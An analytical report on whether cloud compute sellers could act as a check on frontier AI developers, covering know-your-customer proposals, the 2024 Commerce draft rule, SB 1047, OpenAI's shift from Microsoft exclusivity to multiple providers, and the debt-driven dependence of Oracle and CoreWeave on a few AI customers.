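Sellers could improve those odds by comparing customer lists, but competitors that share such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim ask the US antitrust authorities for guidance and point out that the authorities have already accepted companies sharing information about cyberattacks. Sellers could also use private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest.

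### Sellers with a stake in the developer

Heim and colleagues warn that sellers with close financial ties to a developer have an unusually strong incentive to collude with it on false reports, because both companies profit when the developer makes rapid progress. They give Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as examples. They suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and possibly antitrust limits on the closest partnerships. They do not cite a case of a seller filing a false report.

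The argument weakens the case for using exclusivity, a contract term that ties a developer to one compute seller, as a safeguard. An exclusive seller is well placed to check its customer because it sees the whole training run and the developer can't easily switch sellers. But if the seller got exclusivity by investing in the developer, it also stands to lose the most from a delay. An independent seller may see only part of the developer's work, but it gains less by hiding a problem.

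A reporting duty would change the incentives of both kinds of seller, because a false report to a government could lead to prosecution.

### The 2024 proposed rule

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their training runs above 10^26 operations. It also directed the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which combined these reports with identity checks that an earlier order had called for. It would have required American cloud companies to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, contact information and IP addresses. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or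 owned at least 25% of it, and to keep the records for two years after an account closed. Each company would also have had to set out when it would refuse or close an account it could not verify.

The training reports covered runs in which foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A company that knew or should have known about such a run and failed to report it could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

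The rule would have done little to constrain OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are American and their cloud providers would not have had to report on them. It also gave officials no power to stop a training run just because the finished model might be dangerous. Officials could restrict the accounts of foreign customers linked to cyberattacks, but first they had to consider whether this would put American cloud companies at a significant competitive disadvantage.

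### What cloud companies told the Commerce Department

Competition was a prominent theme in the industry's response. When the department first asked for views in 2021, some companies and trade groups warned that restrictions on foreign accounts would send business to foreign cloud companies. The 2024 draft drew nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman's *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*.

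Amazon Web Services said the rule would harm national security by "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" (Friedman 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). The US-China Business Council called the provisions "overly broad" and also feared for American companies' competitiveness (USCBC 2024). The Computer & Communications Industry Association and ten other trade associations wrote in a joint letter that foreign customers might avoid American sellers if they thought their personal data would reach the police (CCIA 2024). The associations added that sellers do not readily have information about how customers train their models.

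These predictions about foreign competitors came from companies that wanted a lighter rule. Amazon would not have lost customers to Microsoft or Google over the checks, because all three would have had to run the same checks. A business that needs a few servers might well switch to a foreign company, but a frontier developer would find that much harder, because the five companies known to have a large enough site in mid-2026 were all American.

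Microsoft, which had called for KYC checks a year earlier, asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024). The two positions are compatible because Microsoft had called for checks on advanced AI, while the draft covered foreign customers of almost any cloud service. The Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, likewise wrote that KYC requirements could play an important role if they focused on the most capable models.

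The Commerce Department did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed the department to make cloud companies report on AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order, Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term and did not revoke.

### California's SB 1047 and the bills in Congress

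California came close to imposing broader duties when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered operators of clusters above 10^20 operations per second, the same size as in Biden's order. Whenever a customer rented enough compute to train a model above the bill's threshold, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request.

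Unlike the federal draft, SB 1047 applied to American customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It also required operators to be able to shut down a customer's training or hosting promptly, but did not specify when they should do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, puts duties on frontier developers but not on compute sellers.

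The main proposals in Congress in 2026 also focused on developers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This might prevent California from reviving SB 1047's duties for operators of computing clusters. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Another House bill would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

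Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Remote Access Security Act would affect sellers more directly, though its purpose is to control foreign access to American chips.

If the law placed duties on developers instead, sellers could still help enforce them. A regulator that doubted a developer's report could compare it with the seller's usage records, if it had the legal power to demand them.

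### Objections

Critics of the 2024 draft worried about the privacy of ordinary customers. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argues that a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without identifying all of them, so it would have to collect personal information about Americans too. CCIA also feared that foreign governments might demand the data or copy the rule to target dissidents and journalists. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) describes a threat to free speech online.

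A high compute threshold addresses most of the privacy concern, since journalists don't rent 38,000 H100s. Heim and colleagues add that privacy law mainly protects individuals and restricts data about companies less. Commercial secrets are still a problem. Usage records could reveal when a developer is training its next model and how large the run is, and the hyperscalers that hold those records build competing models. A seller would have to keep the records from its own AI teams.

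The law also limits what the government can order. The 2024 draft relied on emergency powers over foreign transactions, and CCIA argued that these do not extend to dealings between Americans or to the flow of information. In their letter, the trade associations asked how the reports would fit with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of customer records without legal process.

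The Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches also applies. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping and reporting rules in 1974, which favours a scheme modelled on banking. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers without giving the hotel a chance to object first. Congress could probably avoid both problems with a law that requires narrow reports and lets sellers challenge demands for more. Heim and colleagues agree that the government would need new legislation to oversee domestic developers through their sellers.

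Another concern is that these schemes would let compute sellers, which are private companies, impose conditions on developers by withholding a service they need. Some sellers compete with the developers they would judge, and a developer that a seller refused under its own terms might have nowhere to appeal. Under a legal scheme, officials could make the decision and the seller would only carry it out, and Heim and colleagues want developers to have a right of appeal. These safeguards would not cover the voluntary refusals that Heim and colleagues also encourage. Competition offers some protection in those cases because a harmless developer that one seller treats unfairly can go to another, although a dangerous developer can do the same.

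Smaller sellers may find the checks harder to afford. Most members of i2Coalition, the trade group that submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), are small or medium-sized businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between 25 and 1,837 companies would have to comply. Designing a customer identification programme would cost each company about $9,440, and updating it would cost between $4,872 and $39,624 a year.

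Those sums are negligible for a neocloud with a frontier developer as a customer. More advanced checks, such as software that recognises training runs, could cost much more. Heim and colleagues accept that this cost might keep new sellers out and strengthen the hyperscalers, so they suggest that government agencies help provide free tools.

The last objection is that developers and sellers could move to countries without such checks, so Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt them. They suggest that the United States and its allies could encourage this by selling advanced chips only to countries that adopt the same checks, much as access to American banks depends on following anti-money-laundering rules. The US export rule of November 2026 already uses control over chips to influence foreign data centers, though for a different purpose.

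Such a policy could hurt American chip companies, and it would work only while the United States and its allies led in chipmaking. Some governments might also offer light regulation to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. But a frontier developer could not move abroad quickly, because it would first have to find or build a site there with hundreds of thousands of chips.

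## OpenAI's move from one cloud provider to many, 2019–2026

In 2019 OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. By November 2026 it had contracts with at least six compute sellers: Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon and TensorWave. Microsoft had no competitor for OpenAI's business for more than five years, and its conduct then gives some idea of how willing a sole seller is to refuse a developer.

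### The exclusive years

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and that building a product to raise the money would have changed its focus. Instead, it planned to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling that technology.

In their joint press release, the companies also described a computing platform that would follow their shared principles on ethics and trust, and called this a critical reason for the partnership (Microsoft, 2019). The release did not explain what Microsoft would do if OpenAI departed from those principles.

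Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology and let it place 20 engineers inside the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged that this would make one in ten engineers at OpenAI a Microsoft employee. Few compute sellers work that closely with a customer, so Microsoft was unusually well placed to notice a dangerous project.

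Nadella testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accuses the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping it do so. His testimony showed how much Microsoft had come to depend on OpenAI, its customer. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it took scarce computing power away from its own AI teams and left much of the core development to OpenAI. In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

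So Microsoft was in the position where a refusal would matter most, but it also had strong reasons not to refuse. Turning down a training run would have delayed the models it was building its own products on and put a return of seven times its investment at risk.

It is also unclear how far Microsoft's rights went. Nadella told the jury that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control, a distinction that Musk's lawyers tried to challenge, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft would not have needed operational control to decline an order for more chips. But the companies' announcements do not make clear on what grounds it could have declined one, or whether OpenAI could then have bought the chips elsewhere.

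### How the exclusivity ended

The companies loosened their agreement in three steps, each with separate terms for the computing power OpenAI buys and the right to sell its finished models. Much of what they agreed on selling the models concerns OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses them.

| Date | Computing power for OpenAI | Sale of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
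| July 2019 | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider | Microsoft is the preferred partner |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has a right of first refusal on new capacity; OpenAI may build its own, mainly for research and training | The API stays exclusive to Azure |
| October 2025 | The right of first refusal ends; OpenAI commits to buying another $250 billion of Azure services | The API stays exclusive to Azure until OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, except for US national security customers |
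| April 2026 | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud, but they launch first on Azure |

The first step, which mattered most for training, came on January 21, 2025, when Microsoft announced that a right of first refusal would replace its exclusivity on new capacity (Microsoft, 2025). When OpenAI wanted more chips, Microsoft could take the order first, but if it declined, OpenAI could go to a rival. A right of first refusal therefore does not let a seller stop a training run by declining an order. Microsoft could in principle still have switched off the machines it already ran for OpenAI, but it could no longer keep OpenAI from getting new ones elsewhere.

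In the same announcement, Microsoft said it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, which suggests that OpenAI had needed Microsoft's permission until then.

OpenAI (2025) announced the second step on October 28, 2025, as part of a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27% of the company afterward, a stake then worth around $135 billion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

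The published terms of the October agreement also included one limit on computing power, which applied to Microsoft, the seller, rather than OpenAI, the customer. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, its models had to stay below certain compute thresholds until OpenAI declared AGI. Those thresholds were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

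By then OpenAI was already buying from others. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2025 to use Google's cloud to run its services. Epoch AI listed Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers at the end of that year.

### Amazon and the April 2026 amendment

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Foley adds that OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, for certain workloads. OpenAI's AWS commitments total $138 billion, a little over half of its extra Azure commitment.

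Amazon also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft's exclusive rights were still in force, and it hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not go to court. One reason may be that OpenAI's commitments made up about $281 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. A seller that hesitates to enforce a commercial right against a customer of that size would probably hesitate to impose a safety condition too.

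On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again, in at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Under the terms in their joint statement (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI, while OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. GeekWire cites a report in The Information that puts that total at $38 billion.

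The amendment let OpenAI sell its finished models through other cloud providers. The press treated it as the end of Microsoft's exclusivity, but it changed little for training, since OpenAI had already been free to buy computing power anywhere for six months. The day after the amendment, Amazon announced that it would host OpenAI's models, and in October OpenAI brought them to Google Cloud as well, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports.

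Microsoft therefore kept control over where OpenAI's models were hosted for more than a year after it lost control over where they were trained. Until April 2026, it could have taken OpenAI's API offline, at least for a time, by refusing to run it, because almost no other cloud company had the right to offer it. If Microsoft refused now, business customers could reach the same models through Amazon or Google. The new terms also provide for a refusal, since OpenAI's products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need.

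In November OpenAI added the neocloud TensorWave as a provider. TensorWave will spread the capacity over several American sites and expects to finish by early 2028, according to Dina. It is the first neocloud that OpenAI and the chip designer AMD have publicly named as a provider under their partnership. Neither company has disclosed the price, or whether OpenAI will use the chips for training or hosting.

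### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft took part in a formal safety check on OpenAI's models while it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, describes a joint Deployment Safety Board whose procedures the two companies set up in 2021, before any law required them.

When a model crossed a capability threshold the companies had agreed on, the board reviewed it before its first release or before either company put it into further products. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. After the board's review, Microsoft ran its own review of the model as part of a finished product. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

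This resembles one of the milder steps open to a compute seller, requiring safety tests before a release. But the board reviewed models when one of the companies wanted to release them, after OpenAI had trained them on Azure, so it controlled deployment and not the supply of chips. Microsoft's description of the board mentions no model that it stopped or delayed, and does not explain what happened if the two companies disagreed.

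The board also did not depend on exclusivity. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into products such as Copilot, and any company that builds a developer's models into its products can insist on reviewing them first, even if the developer uses several cloud providers. None of the three announcements that loosened the agreement mentions the board.

### The reported test in India

According to accounts that surfaced in 2024 and again at the Musk trial, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine with users in India before the board had approved it.

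There is mixed evidence that Microsoft put an updated GPT-4 into Bing in India before testing it properly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, spoke out in 2024 with other current and former staff. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that his only specific complaint was that some colleagues thought Microsoft had done this, which Microsoft denied. In 2026 AIChief's *Musk’s lawsuit puts OpenAI’s safety to the test* treated the deployment as fact, and as one of the reasons OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023.

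Microsoft had earlier confirmed that it tested chatbots in India. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, it said the tests began in late 2020 and were based on "earlier models". The statement does not establish whether a later test used GPT-4.

If the accounts are right, Microsoft, the compute seller, was the one that skipped the safety review. Another episode makes this more plausible. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, OpenAI warned Microsoft to move slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing because it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange answers, and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Proposals to use compute sellers as a check assume that the seller will be at least as cautious as its customer. But a hyperscaler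 that puts its customer's models into its own products may be in more of a hurry than the customer.

### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Its members cited a "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns about safety protocols, according to Luciano-Adams. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, left with him.

By the next day Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ the people who left. Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the board. It made employees' existing threats to resign far more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. He and Brockman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

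Nadella gave commercial reasons for the offer. He feared a mass departure would be very bad for both companies. Courthouse News reports that he also wanted to assure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a competitor or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He said he could not get a clear explanation from the board and suspected that jealousy played a part.

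Nadella also had a say in who replaced the directors. He objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, who had served on Amazon's board, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He proposed mostly general business leaders and testified, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." According to GeekWire, he said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it.

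This is the clearest case of Microsoft using its influence over OpenAI while it was the exclusive seller, and Microsoft used that influence to keep the company running under the same management. Its computing power probably helped make the job offer credible, because the researchers needed chips and Microsoft already ran the ones they were using. Microsoft's intervention weakened the only body inside OpenAI that had just tried to restrain its chief executive.

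Still, the episode is an imperfect guide to how Microsoft would have treated a dangerous training run. Nobody asked Microsoft to cut off OpenAI's computing power, and the board gave it little information to act on. Microsoft might have responded differently to an explicit warning about a particular model.

Microsoft is not known to have withheld computing power from OpenAI on safety grounds. No such case appears in Microsoft's 2023 account of the Deployment Safety Board, the announcements of the agreements, or the coverage of Nadella's testimony. A quiet refusal, or a delay that looked like an ordinary chip shortage, could have gone unreported.

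### Why OpenAI added sellers

The companies have given commercial reasons for the changes. OpenAI needed more computing power than one seller would provide. Microsoft had already had to choose between OpenAI and its own AI teams, and when it consented to new building in January 2025, it presented this as further support for OpenAI. Verdict describes the practical effect of the April amendment as access to more computing resources and partnerships with other companies.

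Speed was also a selling point. When he announced the contract, TensorWave's president, Piotr Tomasik, said the companies able to support frontier AI would be those that could deliver hundreds of megawatts reliably and quickly.

OpenAI wanted to sell its finished models to customers of other clouds. Many large companies have committed to spending a certain amount with Google, and they can now count purchases of OpenAI's models towards it. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, sees a general shift towards using several suppliers to avoid dependence on one. His colleague Wes Miller thinks the April amendment should also distract regulators who had worried about Microsoft locking in its customers.

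Safety conditions are not among these reasons. The October 2025 agreement does mention safety, but in a clause that extends Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". The same agreement allows OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they meet certain capability criteria. Once OpenAI releases such a model, no compute seller can make it unavailable by refusing to host it.

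Companies seldom discuss disputes in press releases, so their silence about safety conditions is weak evidence that there was no dispute over them. The Musk trial is somewhat better evidence, because it made internal emails and a board memo public. The reported testimony covers Microsoft's returns, its dependence on OpenAI and its role in choosing directors, but no dispute over safety conditions on computing power. A shortage of chips is enough to explain why OpenAI turned to other providers.

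### Did OpenAI escape a check?

On one reading, OpenAI escaped a possible check when it moved to several providers. Until January 2025, Microsoft was its only supplier of computing power, had the right to place engineers inside OpenAI, and sat on a joint board that reviewed its models. If Microsoft had become seriously alarmed, it could have delayed the next model by refusing to provide the chips. It can't do that now, because OpenAI has other suppliers and trained GPT-6 Astra on Oracle's chips in Abilene.

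Microsoft's power to refuse may have been valuable even though the company never used it. The models Microsoft hosted while it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider were much weaker than today's, so it had less reason to refuse. The power might have become important only later, after Microsoft had lost it.

A sole supplier that rarely refuses can be as likely to block a training run as several suppliers that each refuse much more often. Suppose Microsoft, as OpenAI's only supplier, would have refused an alarming training run 5% of the time. In mid-2026, five of OpenAI's current suppliers either had a large enough site or expected to have one soon: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If they decide independently, each would have to refuse about 55% of the time for there to be a 5% chance that all five refuse.

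The other reading is that no check was lost, because Microsoft had never acted as one. In 2023 it sided with OpenAI's chief executive against the directors who had fired him, released a product faster than OpenAI advised and, if the reports from India are right, ignored its own review board. OpenAI had no other cloud provider to turn to at the time, so fear of losing a customer to a competitor cannot explain these decisions. Microsoft's investment and its need for OpenAI's models are better explanations, and its financial interest has continued after the exclusivity ended. OpenAI's financing round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion, which would make a 27% stake worth about $230 billion.

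The second reading fits the known facts better. They suggest Microsoft's chance of refusing was close to zero for any model of that period. But they don't show how Microsoft would have treated a model its own engineers considered dangerous, because no such case is known.

OpenAI's history is also a poor test of the effect of competition alone. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider by investing in it, so during the years without competition Microsoft also had a large stake in OpenAI's success. An exclusive seller without such a stake might have behaved differently, though it is hard to see why a developer would have accepted one. Amazon has also invested in OpenAI, but without becoming its exclusive provider, so two of OpenAI's largest suppliers now profit when its value rises.

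OpenAI's move to many providers reduced what any one seller can see of its computing, whether or not that seller would have acted on it. When Microsoft supplied all of OpenAI's cloud computing, it could have checked a claim about a training run against its own records. Each seller now has records only for its own machines, so a government that wanted complete records would have to collect them from at least six companies.

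### Building or leasing

OpenAI could have avoided depending on any seller of computing power by owning its chips, as Google DeepMind's parent company does. In January 2025 it seemed to be moving toward ownership with Stargate, a roughly $500 billion data center venture whose first backers were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

In 2026 OpenAI turned back towards leasing computing power. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* reports that OpenAI stopped relying mainly on Stargate and made more use of outside providers such as AWS, Microsoft and Oracle. Malone, its head of data centers, left in August after about 17 months, and in October OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju in charge of its data centers and computing.

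OpenAI's projected spending on computing through 2030 fell from around $1.4 trillion to roughly $600 billion in February 2026, then rose to about $750 billion as it signed new contracts. These figures may not all cover the same commitments, but even the lowest is far more than OpenAI could pay from its current revenue, which makes leasing attractive.

OpenAI is still building, and controls more than half a dozen sites under development, including Abilene and newer ones in Wisconsin with Oracle. But Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, Stargate's flagship site, and could in principle cut OpenAI off there, just as Microsoft could on Azure. Building through Stargate has therefore made OpenAI less independent of compute sellers than "building" suggests.

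OpenAI's return to leasing preserves a possible check on the company, because more of its computing power remains under the control of suppliers that could withdraw it. But each supplier provides only part of that power, and some are building their part for OpenAI alone. TensorWave's 457 megawatts, its largest deployment so far, will have no other tenant. If TensorWave refused to serve OpenAI, it would have to find another customer for AMD chips on that scale or leave the sites idle.

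## Oracle and CoreWeave: sellers that depend on a few AI customers

Oracle and CoreWeave borrow heavily to build data centers for a few AI developers. Either company might struggle to repay its lenders if it cut off a large customer, even if no competitor wanted that customer.

### How the business works

A seller of this kind signs a developer to a contract of five years or more and uses the contract to raise money. The seller buys chips, builds or leases a site, and repays its lenders from the developer's payments. When CoreWeave went public in 2025, most of its revenue came from "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips.

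CoreWeave warns investors in its *2025 Annual Report* that it expects to commit substantial resources to new sites, including long-term power contracts, before it has customers for them.

Suppose a site costs $10 billion and the seller borrows $8 billion of that at 8% interest over five years. Its yearly loan payment is:

8 × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08^−5) ≈ $2.0 billion

If the customer pays $3 billion a year, running the site costs $0.5 billion and the seller owes its lenders $2 billion, the seller has $0.5 billion left over. If it cuts the customer off and needs six months to find another at the same price, it earns $1.5 billion that year. It spends $0.25 billion running the site and still owes its lenders $2 billion, which leaves it $0.75 billion short. Amazon could cover the gap from its other businesses, but a seller with only this site might default.

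### Oracle's debt and its contract with OpenAI

Oracle has another business to fall back on. Companies pay it nearly $20 billion a year to support software they have already installed, according to *Oracle, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' close reading of Oracle's annual report. But Oracle's building programme costs far more than that. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, its operations produced $32.0 billion in cash, and it spent $55.7 billion on capital investment. Its borrowings rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion.

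Oracle's borrowing costs also rose, from 6.10% on the 40-year bonds it issued in September 2025 to 6.85% on those it issued five months later. It warned investors that its data center leases typically do not match its customer contracts in length or price, so it could still owe rent on a site after the customer left.

Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion in contracted future revenue at the end of August. Oracle does not disclose how much of this comes from OpenAI. The usual figure, about $300 billion, comes from press reports, and Cape Fear Advisors could not find it in Oracle's filings or in either company's statements. If that figure is right, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the total. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Bank of America estimated OpenAI's share at more than half of the $638 billion Oracle had under contract in May.

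Most of Oracle's dependence on OpenAI is still to come. No customer provided 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI paid it less than $6.7 billion that year. But in June 2025 Oracle disclosed a contract with an unnamed customer and said it expected the contract to bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. That customer seems likely to be OpenAI, and the yearly payments would equal almost half of Oracle's total revenue in fiscal 2026.

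Oracle has passed part of the cost to its customers. Oracle (2026) reported that by June 2026 they had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware, which reduces the amount it has to raise. This should make losing a customer less dangerous for Oracle, but it may also make a refusal less effective. A developer that supplied its own chips presumably still owns them, so Oracle could deny it use of the data center but might have to return the chips.

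### CoreWeave's largest customers

CoreWeave already gets most of its revenue from Microsoft. Its revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.92 billion in 2024, when Microsoft provided 62% and an unnamed customer another 15%, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's share rose to 67% in 2025, according to *Primary documents*, a collection of extracts from CoreWeave's filings.

CoreWeave's future revenue is more evenly spread among customers. At the start of 2025, its largest customer accounted for about 85% of the revenue it had under contract. By the third quarter, no customer accounted for more than about 35%, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. CoreWeave had signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta that had probably brought in little revenue by then. Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave had $104.2 billion under contract by mid-2026 and added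 roughly $25 billion more early in the third quarter.

So CoreWeave would survive the loss of one customer more easily than it would have two years earlier, if its lenders gave it time to find another. In 2024 it made $324 million from its operations but lost $863 million after interest and other costs. Its annual report lists its "substantial indebtedness" and its reliance on a few customers among the main risks to the business.

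Boardroom Alpha reproduces a CoreWeave loan agreement whose definitions refer to the company's March 2025 contract with OpenAI. Lenders that rely on a contract usually want a say before the borrower ends it. If CoreWeave needs consent from these lenders, it could not cut OpenAI off on its own, and the lenders would have little reason to agree.

CoreWeave announced that it would also issue OpenAI $350 million of its stock as part of the deal, which was worth up to $11.9 billion. A stake of that size probably gives OpenAI little control over CoreWeave's decisions.

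Nscale, a newer neocloud, is even more dependent on a few customers. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nscale had revenue of $33.0 million in 2025 and, by the end of August 2026, contracts worth $103.4 billion, more than 3,100 times as much. Its agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft, worth up to $44.6 billion and $43.8 billion, account for about 85% of that total. Nscale has yet to build most of what it has sold, and it could hardly raise the money to finish if it refused either customer.

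### Two buyers with most of the contracts

The sellers' largest customers are often the same two companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing power:

| Buyer | Signed contracts, November 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | 47% |
| Anthropic | $671.5 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | $70.9 billion | 5% |
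| Meta | $65.2 billion | 4% |
| All others | about $32 billion | 2% |

These amounts overstate what buyers have firmly promised, because AIStockWire counts some contracts at their maximum value. They also leave out most of the computing that companies such as Google do on their own chips.

Among the sellers, Oracle and Microsoft have about $300 billion each and Amazon has $248 billion. All of Oracle's total and most of Microsoft's come from OpenAI, while Amazon's is divided between OpenAI and Anthropic.

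This concentration makes it hard to replace a customer. Buyers other than OpenAI and Anthropic have together signed contracts worth about $168 billion, little more than half of what OpenAI is due to pay Oracle. If Oracle turned OpenAI away, only Anthropic would be a customer of similar size, and it also trains frontier models. A seller worried about one developer's safety practices might accept the other, but if it were worried about frontier training in general, it would have no customer of that size.

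Anthropic cannot cancel $441.7 billion of its contracts at will. That protects the sellers if Anthropic wants to leave, but probably not if they refuse to serve it. Anthropic can end its minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a material breach and does not fix it, and cutting off a customer without valid grounds would presumably count as such a breach. The public documents do not show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts.

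### Would anyone believe a threat to terminate?

A seller can impose conditions by threatening to end a contract only if the customer believes the threat. If Oracle ended its contract with OpenAI, it could lose around $300 billion in future revenue and raise doubts about whether it could repay its debts. OpenAI therefore has good reason to doubt that Oracle would do so over anything short of a catastrophe, and this would be true even if Oracle had no competitors.

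But OpenAI also depends on Oracle, because no other seller could replace Abilene quickly. Oracle hands over its sites in stages, and it delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene between June and August 2026. Oracle would still need grounds to hold back the next batch for a month, but doing so would cost it far less than ending the contract, so OpenAI would have more reason to take that threat seriously.

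The best evidence that sellers could afford to refuse AI developers is the demand for used chips. Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's co-chief executive, told analysts in September that customers had renewed or taken over every GPU contract that expired that quarter, at prices 20% higher than before. Most of those chips were at least four years old, according to *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of the call by 龙. Oracle's customers were using 97.9% of its GPUs. CoreWeave's chief executive had said in August that its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out".

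At those prices, a seller would gain by replacing a customer. Rallies' *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk* also reports that Oracle's managers have said they can move AI capacity from one customer to another within hours. A seller would therefore have lost little by refusing an ordinary customer in 2026.

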